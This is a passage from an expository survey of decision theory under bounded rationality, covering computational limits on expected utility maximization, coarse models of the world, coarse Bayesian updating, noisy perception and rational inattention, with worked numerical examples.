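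The host could settle each detail separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. Suppose six guests would be pleased by either fish or red wine, and the other four by either meat or white wine. Fish is more popular than meat, and red more popular than white, so he serves fish with red wine and pleases six guests, although fish with white wine would have pleased all ten.

Computer scientists know the host's problem as MAX 2-SAT. An algorithm that always solved it in polynomial time would prove that P = NP, which means roughly that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. P ≠ NP is unproven, but 88% of the theoretical computer scientists in a 2018 poll believed it. If they are right, no polynomial-time algorithm maximizes the host's expected utility in every case.

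Camara extends this argument to every utility function that treats all the decisions alike and is not a plain sum of the form

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

For any such function, he constructs lotteries that encode either MAX 2-SAT or the corresponding minimization problem, so an agent who could maximize expected utility quickly could also solve those problems quickly. An agent whose utility is a plain sum doesn't face this difficulty, because she can make each decision separately without losing anything. Therefore, if P ≠ NP, choices that are tractable, symmetric between decisions and consistent with expected utility are indistinguishable from narrow bracketing.

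An investor who cares only about her total income can therefore satisfy both the axioms and the time limit only if she is indifferent to risk. Her utility function has the form f(x₁ + … + xₙ), which can be written as a sum with a separate term for each xᵢ only if f is a straight line.

Without the symmetry condition, agents have slightly more freedom. Someone deciding where to live, and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat, can plan her purchases separately for each city and then choose the city. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing, and it remains tractable as long as each decision interacts with few others at a time. To prove that tractable expected utility maximizers must choose this way, he assumes a stronger conjecture, the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis. It implies that the time needed to solve the hardest logical puzzles grows exponentially with their size, even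 for an algorithm given a limited amount of advice for each size.

People bracket narrowly in experiments. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classifies 68–78% of participants as narrow bracketers and 6–13% as considering their decisions together. However, Camara's theorem does not explain why people bracket in small problems, because tractability restricts only how running time grows as problems get larger. An algorithm can memorize the best answer to any particular problem.

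### Doing better by breaking the axioms

An agent whose goals are not a plain sum can stay consistent by acting as if they were. Camara shows how much this can cost, with a construction that works like the following game. An urn contains 100 numbered balls, and someone will draw one. For each number i from 1 to 98, the agent picks one of two tickets:

- a private ticket, which pays $1 if ball i comes up
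- a shared ticket, which pays $1 if ball 99 or ball 100 comes up

The agent's satisfaction is the square root of her total winnings, so she would rather have a good chance of $1 than a small chance of $98. Each shared ticket is twice as likely to pay as the private one, so an agent who brackets narrowly, considering each choice separately, takes 98 shared tickets. Her expected satisfaction is 0.02 × √98, or about 0.20.

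A "greedy" agent makes the decisions in order, taking account of her earlier choices but ignoring the later ones. She first takes a shared ticket. A second shared ticket would raise her satisfaction only from 1 to about 1.41 if ball 99 or 100 came up, which adds 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.008, to her expected satisfaction. A private ticket adds 0.01, so she takes private tickets from then on. Her expected satisfaction is 0.02 + 97 × 0.01 = 0.99, the highest possible. The narrow bracketer gets 20% of the highest possible, and would get only 2% in a similar game with 10,000 balls.

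Camara's theorem applies to a large class of goals, including this one. If an agent's choices are tractable and satisfy the expected utility axioms, the fraction of the best possible result that she can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows. The greedy procedure is also tractable, but it always guarantees at least half of the best possible result. The proof assumes NP ⊄ P/poly, a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. It implies that no fast algorithm can solve the hardest problems in NP, even with a moderate amount of extra information for each problem size.

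The greedy agent violates continuity, the technical condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because she acts as though each decision were infinitely more important than the next. Dropping the continuity axiom would not remove the conflict. Camara describes another agent who works out both the greedy choice and a consistent one, and takes whichever is better by her own standards. She never does worse than the consistent agent, but she effectively uses different utility functions for different menus. She therefore violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids choosing x over y from one menu and y over x from another.

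These guarantees concern worst-case menus, which an agent may rarely face. Camara imagines an algorithm that solves 99% of problems in a minute but takes a year on the rest. An agent who stopped after a minute and settled for a worse option on the unsolved problems would nearly always choose optimally, though her choices as a whole might not fit any utility function.

### What purchases reveal about computing power

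If computational limits conflict with the axioms, the conflict might show up in what people buy. Finding the best basket within a budget can be very hard when goods come in whole units. Suppose a shopper has $10, a roast costs $6 and is worth 9 to her, and each of two cheeses costs $5 and is worth 7. The roast offers the most value per dollar, but if she buys it she can't afford a cheese, so she does better to buy the two cheeses, which are worth 14 together. With 50 such items there are about 10¹⁵ possible baskets.

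Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, prove that limits on computation have no observable consequences in standard consumer theory. If some utility function can explain a set of purchases, so can one that an agent could maximize in polynomial time. Their letter *Complexity and economics* (2011) adds that this function is easy to maximize at every budget, including those the shopper never faced. The theorem assumes a finite record of purchases and a shopper who maximizes some utility function, so the shopper's choices don't violate the axioms.

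The result is possible because a finite record of purchases contains only a few of the choices a shopper would make. Even if her true preferences are very hard to maximize, an analyst can fill in the remaining choices with a utility function that is easier to maximize. That function may predict her future purchases poorly, however. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2012) points out that utility functions constructed from data typically take as much space to describe as the data themselves, and so tend to overfit.

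Camara's theorems are consistent with this one. He assumes that an observer knows what the agent would choose from every possible menu, while the observer in Echenique, Golovin and Wierman sees only a finite list of purchases. He also studies lotteries, where the link between decisions can make it hard to choose even from simple menus. When every outcome is certain and any combination is available, an agent who always prefers more can just take the largest amount in each decision.

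Economists therefore have to be careful when they infer computational limits from choices. There are easy ways to be consistent, so neither satisfying GARP nor violating it shows whether someone could solve a hard problem. For example, a shopper who buys as many apples as she can afford and spends the rest on rolls will satisfy GARP with almost no calculation. The households that violated GARP in the supermarket data could have done something similar, though they would probably have disliked the results.

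Consistency alone therefore takes little computing power, but it is hard to be consistent while also getting what one wants. An economist cannot tell from purchase records how well someone does this without separate evidence about that person's goals. An experimenter could also look for computational limits by making the same choice easier or harder and checking whether people's answers change.

### Agents who cannot work out every logical truth

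Camara's agent may lack the time to find the best option, but expected utility theory has a more basic difficulty with limited reasoners because it assumes that agents know every logical truth. Economists such as Barton Lipman call this assumption logical omniscience. Suppose someone offers an agent $1 if a very remote digit of π is a 7. The digit is a mathematical fact, so a logically omniscient agent assigns the bet a probability of 0 or 1. An agent who cannot calculate the digit needs some other way to value the bet.

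Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, replace the axioms with standards for an endless series of decisions. On day t the agent chooses an option, estimates that it will earn eₜ, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. It also has access to a collection of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option each day and promise a certain reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

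- It does not overestimate its rewards in the long run. The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T days has no limit above zero as T grows.
- It gives every ambitious hypothesis a fair trial. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must follow its advice on some days as a test, and the total by which rewards fall short of its promises must grow without limit.

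Suppose that each day the agent can either bet $1 on a new remote digit or take 20 cents for certain. One hypothesis always recommends taking the 20 cents and promises a reward of 20 cents. Because this promise is always correct, the agent can never reject the hypothesis, and from some day on its estimates must be at least 20 cents. Since the agent does not overestimate in the long run, its average reward must also reach 20 cents. If it cannot predict the digits with the computation available to it, its bets will win only about one time in ten. It must therefore take the 20 cents on all but a vanishing fraction of days, in effect treating the digits as random even though they are deterministic.

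Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis starts with some money and bids the reward it predicts. The winner pays its bid, determines which option the agent takes and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that keeps predicting too much reward runs out of money. The procedure needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves.

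The new standards also cover situations where no agent can pick the best option. Suppose box A contains 50 cents. Box B contains $1 if a computer running a copy of the agent's program predicts that the agent will take A, and is empty otherwise. An agent who takes A gets 50 cents but could have had $1, and an agent who takes B gets nothing but could have had 50 cents. A boundedly rational inductive agent still learns to take box A almost every time, for the same reason that it learns to take the 20 cents.

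This theory does not require transitivity, independence or any other axiom to hold for a particular decision. The agent may make cyclic choices for a million days and still meet both conditions, because they apply only in the limit. It may also have to keep trying options that look inferior to test new hypotheses, as Kacelnik's animals do when they sample a poorer source of food. No finite record of choices can show that an agent violates the conditions, so an experimenter cannot use them on their own to detect irrationality.

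## Theorems about agents with coarse or incomplete models of the world

Salant's and Camara's agents know what each option leads to, and lack only the memory or time to find the best one. Real agents usually know less. They leave out some possibilities and lump others together, and several theorems describe when this makes their choices inconsistent.

### Savage's small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to agents who are not given probabilities. He defined an act as a rule that assigns a consequence to each state of the world. If an agent's preferences over acts satisfy his seven postulates, the agent behaves as if it assigned a personal probability to every event and maximized expected utility. One postulate, the sure-thing principle, is the counterpart of the independence axiom for lotteries. It requires that an agent's preference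 between two acts not depend on the states in which both acts have the same consequence.

Ideally, the states would cover everything that matters to the agent. Savage thought nobody could manage this, even when planning a picnic. People instead isolate a small world, a coarse representation for one decision. In one of his examples, a man wonders whether to buy a sedan or a convertible. He may treat each car as a consequence that brings a definite pleasure, but buying the convertible is itself a gamble, because how much he will enjoy it depends on matters such as whether he gets a holiday somewhere warm.

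Savage saw that a small world can satisfy every postulate and still yield the wrong probabilities when the value of a prize depends on the event the agent is betting on. Suppose a woman thinks that sun and rain are equally likely tomorrow. A sun ticket wins her a picnic hamper if the sun shines, and a rain ticket wins her the same hamper if it rains. The hamper is worth 3 to her in the sun but only 1 in the rain, so the sun ticket is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the rain ticket 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In a small world where the hamper has one fixed utility, she can value the sun ticket three times as much only if she thinks sun is three times as likely, so her small-world probabilities are 75% for sun and 25% for rain.

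In general, if P(s) is the probability of state s in the detailed model, and d(s) is how much better the prize is than nothing in that state, the small world assigns an event E the probability

Q(E) = [sum of P(s)d(s) over the states in E] / [sum of P(s)d(s) over all states].

Q obeys all the laws of probability, so her bets on hampers reveal no problem. (Savage's postulates require infinitely many states, but a spinner that does not affect the hamper's value can supply them.) Savage called a small world of this kind a pseudo-microcosm.

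A second prize can expose the problem. If $10 is worth the same to her in any weather, she is indifferent between winning it in the sun and winning it in the rain, yet she still prefers to win a hamper in the sun. This violates Savage's postulate that the event an agent prefers to bet on must not depend on the prize. The violation disappears if her model distinguishes a hamper in the sun from a hamper in the rain. But Savage's theory also requires her to rank acts that yield any consequence in any state, including impossible combinations such as a hamper in the sun on a rainy day.

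### When a small world is good enough

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which the best choice in a small world is also part of the best plan in the full one. They find two that are jointly sufficient. The first concerns utility, which must have the form

u = u₁ + u₂ + k·u₁·u₂,

where u₁ is the utility of the consequences that the agent considers, u₂ is the utility of those she does not, and k is a constant for which 1 + ku₁ and 1 + ku₂ are always positive. The second is that the events she considers are statistically independent of those she does not.

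If k is not zero, the formula is equivalent to 1 + ku = (1 + ku₁)(1 + ku₂). With independence, she can then take the expected value of each factor separately. The factor she has overlooked is the same for every option she compares, so it cannot change their order. If k is zero, the two utilities add, and she does not need independence.

One utility function of the right form is u(c) = 1 − e^(−αc), where c is an amount of money. Someone with this function feels the same about a given gamble however rich she is. For example, suppose a homeowner has a "badness" score that starts at 1 and doubles with each $100,000 she loses. She faces a 10% risk of a flood that would do $100,000 of damage, and full insurance costs $15,000. The table shows her expected badness, which she wants to keep low.

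| Risks in her model | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| The flood | 1.100 | 1.110 |
| The flood, and a separate 10% risk of losing a $100,000 job | 1.210 | 1.221 |
| The flood, which would also cost her the $100,000 job | 1.300 | 1.221 |

If she thinks only about the flood, she narrowly decides against insurance. Including an unrelated risk to her job multiplies both scores by 1.1, so her decision stays the same. But if the flood would also close her employer, the risks are not independent, and she ought to insure.

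Grant and Quiggin apply the same conditions to an agent who becomes aware of more possibilities over time. They call her sequentially consistent if she would still endorse her past decisions after reconsidering them with her new awareness, but without any information that has arrived since. The homeowner fails this test when she realizes that the flood would cost her the job. She maximized expected utility both before and after, but her best choice differs between the two models. If the conditions hold, telling people about possibilities they have overlooked only gives them more to compute.

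Grant and Quiggin describe their conditions as "quite stringent". They cite Bordley and Hazen, who argued in 1992 that when similar conditions fail, an agent's preferences in the small world may not fit expected utility. The effect of a correlation missing from the model can then look like an unusual attitude to risk.

### Splitting an event in two

David Ahn and Haluk Ergin (2010), in *Framing Contingencies*, study an agent whose probabilities depend on how finely someone has described the possible events. A description divides the states into a partition π, a list of events of which exactly one will happen. The agent attaches a weight ν(E) to each event E and values an act f at

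V(f | π) = Σ [ν(E) / T(π)] · u(f(E)),

where the sum runs over the events E in π, and T(π) is the total weight of all those events. Ahn and Ergin call this partition-dependent expected utility. Under any one description, the ratios ν(E)/T(π) add up to 1, and the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximizer. If the weight of an event always equals the sum of the weights of its parts, the description makes no difference. But if the parts weigh more than the whole, an event seems likelier when someone spells it out. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had reported in 1994 that people's judgments of probability often behave this way.

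For example, suppose a team from either the north (event A) or the south (event B) will win a cup. An agent gives each event a weight of 2, but when someone describes the north as "the northeast or the northwest", she gives each of those parts a weight of 1.5. One ticket pays $100 if the north wins, and another pays $110 if the south wins. Her utility equals the money she receives.

| Description of the north | Probability of A | Value of $100 on A | Probability of B | Value of $110 on B |
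|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The north" | 2/4 = 50% | 50 | 2/4 = 50% | 55 |
| "The northeast or the northwest" | 3/5 = 60% | 60 | 2/5 = 40% | 44 |

She prefers the southern ticket before the split and the northern ticket after it. Each preference is rational under its own description. But they contradict each other, because the first implies that the north's chance of winning is below 52.4% and the second implies that it is above 52.4%.

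A trader can exploit this. She starts with the northern ticket, and he charges her $4 to exchange it for the southern one. He then points out that a northern winner would come from the northeast or the northwest, and charges her $15 to change back. She ends up with her original ticket and $19 less, although she has learned nothing about the teams. This money pump works only because the trader can change the description between trades.

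The options themselves can change the description too. Ahn and Ergin assume that an agent who compares two acts uses the coarsest partition that can describe both. Now add a mixed ticket that pays $100 if the northeast wins and $80 if the northwest wins. Any comparison with this ticket requires the agent to split the north, and its value is then 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 54. She prefers

- the northern ticket to the mixed one (60 against 54)
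- the mixed ticket to the southern one (54 against 44)
- the southern ticket to the northern one (55 against 50).

Her preferences are cyclic even though she maximizes expected utility in each comparison.

If she used the finer description every time, the cycle would disappear, but so it would with any other fixed description that covers all three tickets. The extra detail also doesn't make her probabilities more accurate. If someone divided the south into two parts as well, with weights of 1.5 each, the north's chance of winning would go back to 50%, and she would prefer the southern ticket again. Her probabilities need not converge as the descriptions get finer.

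### Discovering new possibilities

Discovering a new possibility is different from splitting an old one. Suppose a farmer expects sun with probability 60% and rain with probability 40%, and then realizes that it might hail. If he gives hail a probability of 10%, one natural way to adjust the others is to shrink them in proportion, to 54% and 36%. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø called this rule "reverse Bayesianism" in 2013, because it reverses the update he would make by Bayes' rule if he then learned that there would be no hail, which would scale 54% and 36% back up to 60% and 40%.

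Dietrich covers both kinds of change, for outcomes as well as for states. From six axioms, he proves that an agent must revise its probabilities and utilities by three rules:

- Outcomes that keep their description keep their relative utilities. Only the zero point and the unit of the scale may change.
- Events that keep their description keep their relative probabilities.
- Enough events have probabilities that never change, which Dietrich interprets as known, objective risks.

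Under the first two rules, a change in the agent's awareness cannot reverse a preference between two bets if they pay prizes only on events that keep their description and the prizes also keep theirs. The change only scales the advantage of one bet over the other. For example, the farmer's discovery of hail will not reverse his choice between a bet on sun and a bet on rain. The rules do not prevent reversals for bets on an event that someone has split, such as a northern victory in the cup.

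A person who is not thinking about a coin toss cannot represent a bet on it, so she has no preference about that bet until somebody mentions the coin. Dietrich's agents are otherwise rational, so his theorem describes the changes of mind that a limited model can cause without any further error in reasoning.

### Impossible worlds

An agent can also fail to see that two descriptions mean the same thing. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, imagines offering someone either $100 or a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is a 1, and contains $200 otherwise. If the digit is not a 1, as Lipman assumes, the box contains $200 in every logically consistent state of the world, so an agent in standard theory cannot doubt that the money is there. But a cautious person who does not know the digit could sensibly take the $100.

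Lipman represents this choice by adding an "impossible world" in which the digit is a 1. The idea comes from philosophers such as Jaakko Hintikka. Adding every contradictory state to Savage's theory would not work well. If the agent could bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, she would have to compare acts across at least 100,000 states, only one of which is truly possible. Savage's postulates would also require her to have sensible preferences even after learning that envelope a contains $10 more than b, b $10 more than c, and c $10 more than a.

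Lipman derives impossible worlds from the agent's own preferences. He starts with her preferences after each consistent set of information she might receive. If two logically equivalent messages lead her to different preferences, she shows a framing effect, and no expected utility model with only the ordinary states can represent her. Lipman then adds a world in which one message is true and the other false, and the agent maximizes expected utility over this larger, subjective state space.

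In Lipman's construction, one message "covers" another if hearing the second as well would make no difference to the agent. Lipman requires this relation to be transitive, and he requires a message that covers every part of another to cover the whole of it. Transitivity can fail when time is short. With an hour to think, a student might get from a set of axioms to a lemma, or from the lemma to a theorem, but not from the axioms to the theorem. The model therefore suits an agent with fixed blind spots better than one who runs out of time.

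Having such a representation is also a weak form of consistency, because the theorem doesn't restrict what the agent believes each option would pay in the impossible worlds. Lipman shows that, under mild conditions, even a perfectly logical agent who violates the sure-thing principle can be represented as an expected utility maximizer in a large enough state space. The extra states describe the agent's confusion but don't prevent her from losing money because of it. For example, a woman who sees only the formula might sell the box for $100 and then buy it back for $190 once somebody has worked out the digit for her.

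### Cutting a decision tree short

An agent facing a sequence of decisions has to stop thinking ahead at some point. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2025) suggests that Simon's idea of settling for something good enough applies better to choosing a model than to choosing an option within it. His agent draws a tree of decisions and chance events, and cuts off the branches that are too complicated to analyse. At each cut she writes her estimate of the expected utility that a full analysis of the missing branch would have found. She then works backwards from the ends of the tree, averaging at each chance event and taking the best branch at each decision.

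Chess programs choose moves in much the same way. They cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so they stop after some number of moves and estimate the value of the position. In one method, Monte Carlo tree search, the program estimates this value by simulating many continuations of the game.

The agent may also suspect that something could happen that is not in her tree at all. Hammond calls the addition of such a branch "enlivenment". If she gives it a probability η, she values that part of the tree at

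(1 − η)v + ηw,

where v is the value of the branch she has modelled and w is her guess about the value of the surprise. A career worth 50 if all goes as planned, with a 10% chance of a surprise worth 20, is worth 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47. She would then prefer a safe alternative worth 48, although she would have chosen the career if she had ignored the possibility of surprises.

Hammond's main result is that the conditions he had earlier used to justify expected utility in complete trees also justify it in trees that an agent has enlivened and cut short. An agent with a bounded model therefore need not violate the axioms. But the result concerns only how the agent combines her estimates, so she can meet the conditions even when those estimates are very bad. Hammond accepts that a fuller notion of rationality would also require her to have good reasons for her estimates.

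His agents are consistent over time partly because of how he defines consistency. He counts only what an agent actually chooses at each point in the tree, so departing from an earlier plan is not inconsistent. Someone who plans to leave a job after two years, then thinks further ahead and stays, is consistent by this standard. She may still fail Grant and Quiggin's test if her longer tree contains no new information but shows that she should never have taken the job, because her two models then imply different choices for a decision she has already made.

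The player's change of mind can be an improvement, because looking two moves further ahead usually gives her a better estimate of the position. The ticket holder's reversals were not improvements, since the trader told him or her nothing useful. Someone who sees only the two choices could not tell these cases apart.

### Coarse beliefs and the order of evidence

Even an agent with a fixed list of states can be coarse about their probabilities. In Jakobsen (2025), in *Coarse Bayesian Updating*, the agent entertains only certain beliefs. She divides all possible probabilities into ranges and picks one belief to represent each range. When evidence arrives, she works out which range contains the exact Bayesian answer and adopts the belief that represents it. A juror, for example, might use three beliefs about a defendant's guilt:

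| Exact probability of guilt | The juror's belief |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | 10% |
| 30% to 70% | 50% |
| Above 70% | 90% |

A juror starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the defendant is guilty. She updates after each witness and remembers only her current belief. A prosecution witness gives evidence that is three times as likely if the defendant is guilty, and a defence witness gives evidence that is three times as likely if he is innocent. The two cancel out, so a Bayesian would end at 50%.

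| Order of witnesses | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution, defence | Exact answer 75%, so she believes 90% | Exact answer 75%, so she still believes 90% |
| Defence, prosecution | Exact answer 25%, so she believes 10% | Exact answer 25%, so she still believes 10% |

Once she has moved to 90%, the defence witness is not strong enough to move her back. At every moment, she has ordinary probabilities and can maximize expected utility, so a test of her preferences at any one time would find no violation. The inconsistency appears only when somebody compares her beliefs after the same evidence in different orders. It would disappear if she remembered both witnesses and updated on them together, because the exact answer would then be 50%.

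The juror is close to being an exact Bayesian. Jakobsen proves that an agent updates in this coarse way if and only if she meets three conditions, which exact Bayesians also meet:

- Only the relative likelihoods of the evidence affect her belief.
- If either of two signals would lead her to the same belief, she adopts that belief on learning that one of the two has arrived.
- If the evidence points exactly to one of the beliefs she entertains, she adopts it.

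Under mild assumptions, an agent who also satisfies the converse of any one of these conditions is fully Bayesian. For instance, the converse of the first is that evidence with different relative likelihoods must lead to different beliefs.

Someone who has heard the same evidence and applies Bayes' rule exactly can profit from the juror's mistakes. After hearing the prosecution witness first, the juror would pay up to $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if the defendant is guilty, although the evidence makes the ticket worth only $50. Jakobsen measures how much an agent could lose to such an opponent and shows that the maximum loss rises with the distance between the agent's belief and the Bayesian one. He compares this to a money pump, but the opponent profits only on average and may lose on a particular bet.

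In another version of the model, the agent distorts each piece of evidence and then applies Bayes' rule to the result, so the order of the evidence has no effect. She can still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose each witness in a long series is right 80% of the time, and the juror ignores all those who point to innocence. If the defendant is innocent, about one witness in five will still point to guilt. Counting only those, the juror becomes ever more certain that he is guilty.

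### When a finer model makes things worse

Using more categories, a natural remedy for coarse beliefs, can do harm. In a story that fits one of Jakobsen's examples, a dealer thinks a painting is genuine with probability 80%. A laboratory test confirms half of all genuine paintings and never confirms a fake, so an unconfirmed painting is still genuine with probability two thirds. The dealer wins $1 if he correctly says whether the painting is genuine.

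| Beliefs the dealer uses | Verdict if the test does not confirm the painting | Expected win without the test | Expected win with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly fake" (exact answer 0%) and "80% genuine" (anything above) | Genuine | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| The same, plus "33% genuine" for exact answers between 0% and 75% | Fake | $0.80 | $0.60 |

The first dealer barely responds to evidence, but happens to give the right verdict. The second has an extra category for doubtful paintings. When the test does not confirm that a painting is genuine, he moves it into this category, lowers his estimate to 33% and calls it a fake, which is wrong two times out of three. He does worse than the first dealer, and would do better to refuse the test even though it is free. An exact Bayesian never loses, on average, by receiving free information before choosing.

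Jakobsen also proves what it takes for one coarse agent to do at least as well as another in every decision, whatever the evidence. Under mild conditions, the first agent must have finer categories, and any belief she holds that the second doesn't must be exactly correct wherever she uses it. The dealer's new category fails because he uses a single estimate of 33% for everything between 0% and 75%. If he calculated the exact probability throughout that range, he would never do worse than before. A refinement that stops short of this will help in some decisions and hurt in others.

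## Models of noisy perception and limited attention

The agents in the theorems so far know exactly how much they like each outcome. A real person may have stable values but only a rough impression of them when choosing, and so pick the worse option by mistake. These mistakes don't violate regularity if the agent's impression of each option doesn't depend on what else is available, because a new option can then only take choices away from the old ones. Regularity can fail when a new option changes how clearly the agent perceives the old ones, what she believes about them, or how much she bothers to find out.

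### Values that share a limited signal

A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second. Many sensory neurons seem to cope with this limit by scaling down their response to one stimulus when other strong stimuli are present, which neuroscientists call divisive normalization. Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013), in *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*, applied the idea to choice. In a simple version, the brain's signal for option i is

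sᵢ = vᵢ / (c + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) + noise,

where vᵢ is the value of the option and c is a constant. The agent chooses the option with the largest signal.

Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 8, the constant is 2, and each signal has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then someone adds an option worth 4.

| | A and B only | With the third option |
|---|---|---|
| Divisor | 20 | 24 |
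| Average signal for A | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| Average signal for B | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| Chance that A's signal is larger than B's | 92% | 88% |

The values of A and B have not changed, but their signals are now closer together and the noise is as large as before. The third option has an average signal of only 0.167, so the agent almost never chooses it. B's share of choices therefore rises from about 8% to 12%, which violates regularity. The ratio of A to B falls from about 12:1 to 7:1, which violates IIA. More generally, a larger divisor shrinks the values relative to the noise and makes mistakes more likely (Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher, 2017).

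Some direct evidence supports this mechanism. In *Reward-value based gain control*, Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011) found neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys that encode an option's value relative to the other options available. According to Steverson and colleagues, a choice experiment in the 2013 paper by Louie and his co-authors confirmed several of the model's predictions. Biologists have also used normalization to explain the choices of a worm.

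But experimenters disagree about whether a more valuable third option makes people choose worse. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* recounts some experiments that found it does, while *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* sees "little consensus" on whether such an option helps or harms. Divisive normalization also did badly in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, which studied how people represent values they learn from experience. The paper argues that the evidence for divisive normalization is good in the brain's perceptual systems but scant in the regions that represent value.

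### The attraction effect

In the attraction effect, adding a decoy to a pair of options raises the share of people who choose the option that dominates it, meaning the one that beats it on every feature. The decoy is not clearly worse than the other option. In an early experiment by Joel Huber and colleagues, 93 people chose between pairs of cars, restaurants, beers and other products, then chose again two weeks later with a decoy added. The share of the dominating option rose by nine percentage points, as Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) recount in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*.

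The psychologist Douglas Wedell found the same effect with gambles. One problem offered an 83% chance of $12 (A) and a 67% chance of $15 (B), each worth about $10 on average. The decoy was sometimes a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than A in both probability and prize, and sometimes a 62% chance of $13, which is likewise worse than B. In about 20% of such pairs of problems, participants chose A when the decoy was worse than A, and B when the decoy was worse than B. When Wedell placed the decoy so that it favoured neither gamble, the effect disappeared.

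Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson thought that in cases like these "people err by complicating rather than by simplifying the task". On their view, people make comparisons that are irrelevant to the choice, which fits the hypothesis that richer representations make consistency harder. Howes and colleagues argue instead that the comparisons are useful to anyone who cannot calculate exactly what each option is worth.

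Their simplest argument uses three options about which the agent knows nothing. A and B are equally likely to be the better of the two. Now she learns that B is better than D. Of the six possible rankings of A, B and D, three remain:

- B, A, D
- B, D, A
- A, B, D.

B is better than A in two of the three, so she should now choose B. A tennis fan could reason the same way about two unknown players if one of them had just beaten a third.

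The argument also works for gambles when the agent sees only which has the better chance of winning and which has the larger prize. Suppose chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and prizes between $0 and $20, independently of each other. If A has the best chance of three gambles and the middle prize, then on average its chance is 75% and its prize is $10, so it is worth $7.50.

| What the agent sees | Average value of A | Average value of B |
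|---|---|---|
| A has the better chance, B the larger prize | $4.44 | $4.44 |
| The same, plus a decoy worse than A in both respects but worse than B only in its prize | $7.50 | $3.75 |
| The same, plus a decoy worse than B in both respects but worse than A only in its chance | $3.75 | $7.50 |

An agent who always chooses the dominating gamble does twice as well as one who always chooses the other gamble. The first agent has learned something from the menu, just as Sen's guest learned something about his host from the offer of cocaine.

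In the full model, the agent combines these comparisons with a noisy calculation of each gamble's value. Howes and colleagues simulated millions of choices and found that an agent who uses both earns more than one who only calculates. She shows no attraction effect if her calculations are exact, and the effect grows as they get noisier. With three parameters fitted to Wedell's data, the model matched his results with a typical error of 1.2 percentage points and correctly predicted no effect for the neutral decoy. When Howes and colleagues fitted the model only to the choices that went against the effect, it predicted more reversals than people made.

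In the model, the attraction effect is a good policy when options vary at random. It does not help Wedell's participants, because he chose A and B to be worth the same whatever the decoy. A shop could even exploit customers who follow the policy by adding a decoy to sell a particular camera. Howes and colleagues do not think such customers are irrational, because only their estimates change, not their preferences. But the customers' choices still violate regularity, and they can overpay for the camera.

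Jonathan Pettibone gave people two, four, six or eight seconds to look at three options, and the attraction effect was weaker when they had less time. If violations simply came from a lack of thinking time, the effect should have been stronger. Howes and colleagues can explain the result by assuming that time pressure makes people worse at comparing features. But in their model, noise in the comparisons weakens the effect while noise in the calculations strengthens it, so the model could have explained the opposite result too. An experimenter would have to measure the two kinds of noise separately to test the model properly.

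The evidence is mixed on "phantom" options, which are attractive options that people see but cannot choose. The model predicts that a phantom will make the option it dominates less likely to be chosen, because the agent learns that this option is worse than something. In an experiment by Soltani and colleagues, participants saw three gambles for eight seconds before one disappeared, and the phantom did reduce choices of the gamble it dominated. But experiments with consumer products have often found the opposite. In one, 79 of 262 participants consistently favoured the option that the phantom dominated, and only 27 consistently avoided it.

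### Paying for information

Attention is also something an agent can decide how to use. In the theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced, an agent chooses what to learn about her options by weighing the benefits of information against its cost. The theory measures her uncertainty by its entropy,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₘ ln pₘ),

where p₁ to pₘ are the probabilities she gives to the possible states of the world. Information costs λ for each unit by which it is expected to reduce the entropy. This cost is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she would have to ask.

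Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, prove that if option i is worth vᵢ, an agent who uses her attention optimally chooses it with probability

Pᵢ = wᵢe^(vᵢ/λ) / (w₁e^(v₁/λ) + … + wₙe^(vₙ/λ)).

The weight wᵢ is how often she chooses option i on average across all states, so it reflects what she believed before paying attention. When information is easy to acquire, the true values dominate the formula and she nearly always picks the best option, but she mostly follows her prior beliefs when it is hard to acquire. If all options look the same beforehand, the weights are equal and cancel out, which leaves the logit formula that economists have long used to describe random choice.

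Regularity can fail because adding an option can change the weights. In an example with the same structure as one by Matějka and McKay, a shopkeeper decides what to stock tomorrow, when there is a 75% chance of sun.

| Stock | Profit in the sun | Profit in the rain |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | $0 | $100 |
| Bread | $50 | $50 |
| Ice cream | $500 | −$500 |

Suppose he can sell only umbrellas or bread, and λ is $50. The entropy of the weather is 0.56, so learning the weather for certain costs him 0.56 × $50, or $28. If he knew it, he would switch to umbrellas on rainy days and earn an extra $50 a quarter of the time. That averages $12.50, which is less than the $28 cost. Less reliable information would be cheaper, but with these numbers none is worth its cost, so he always sells bread.

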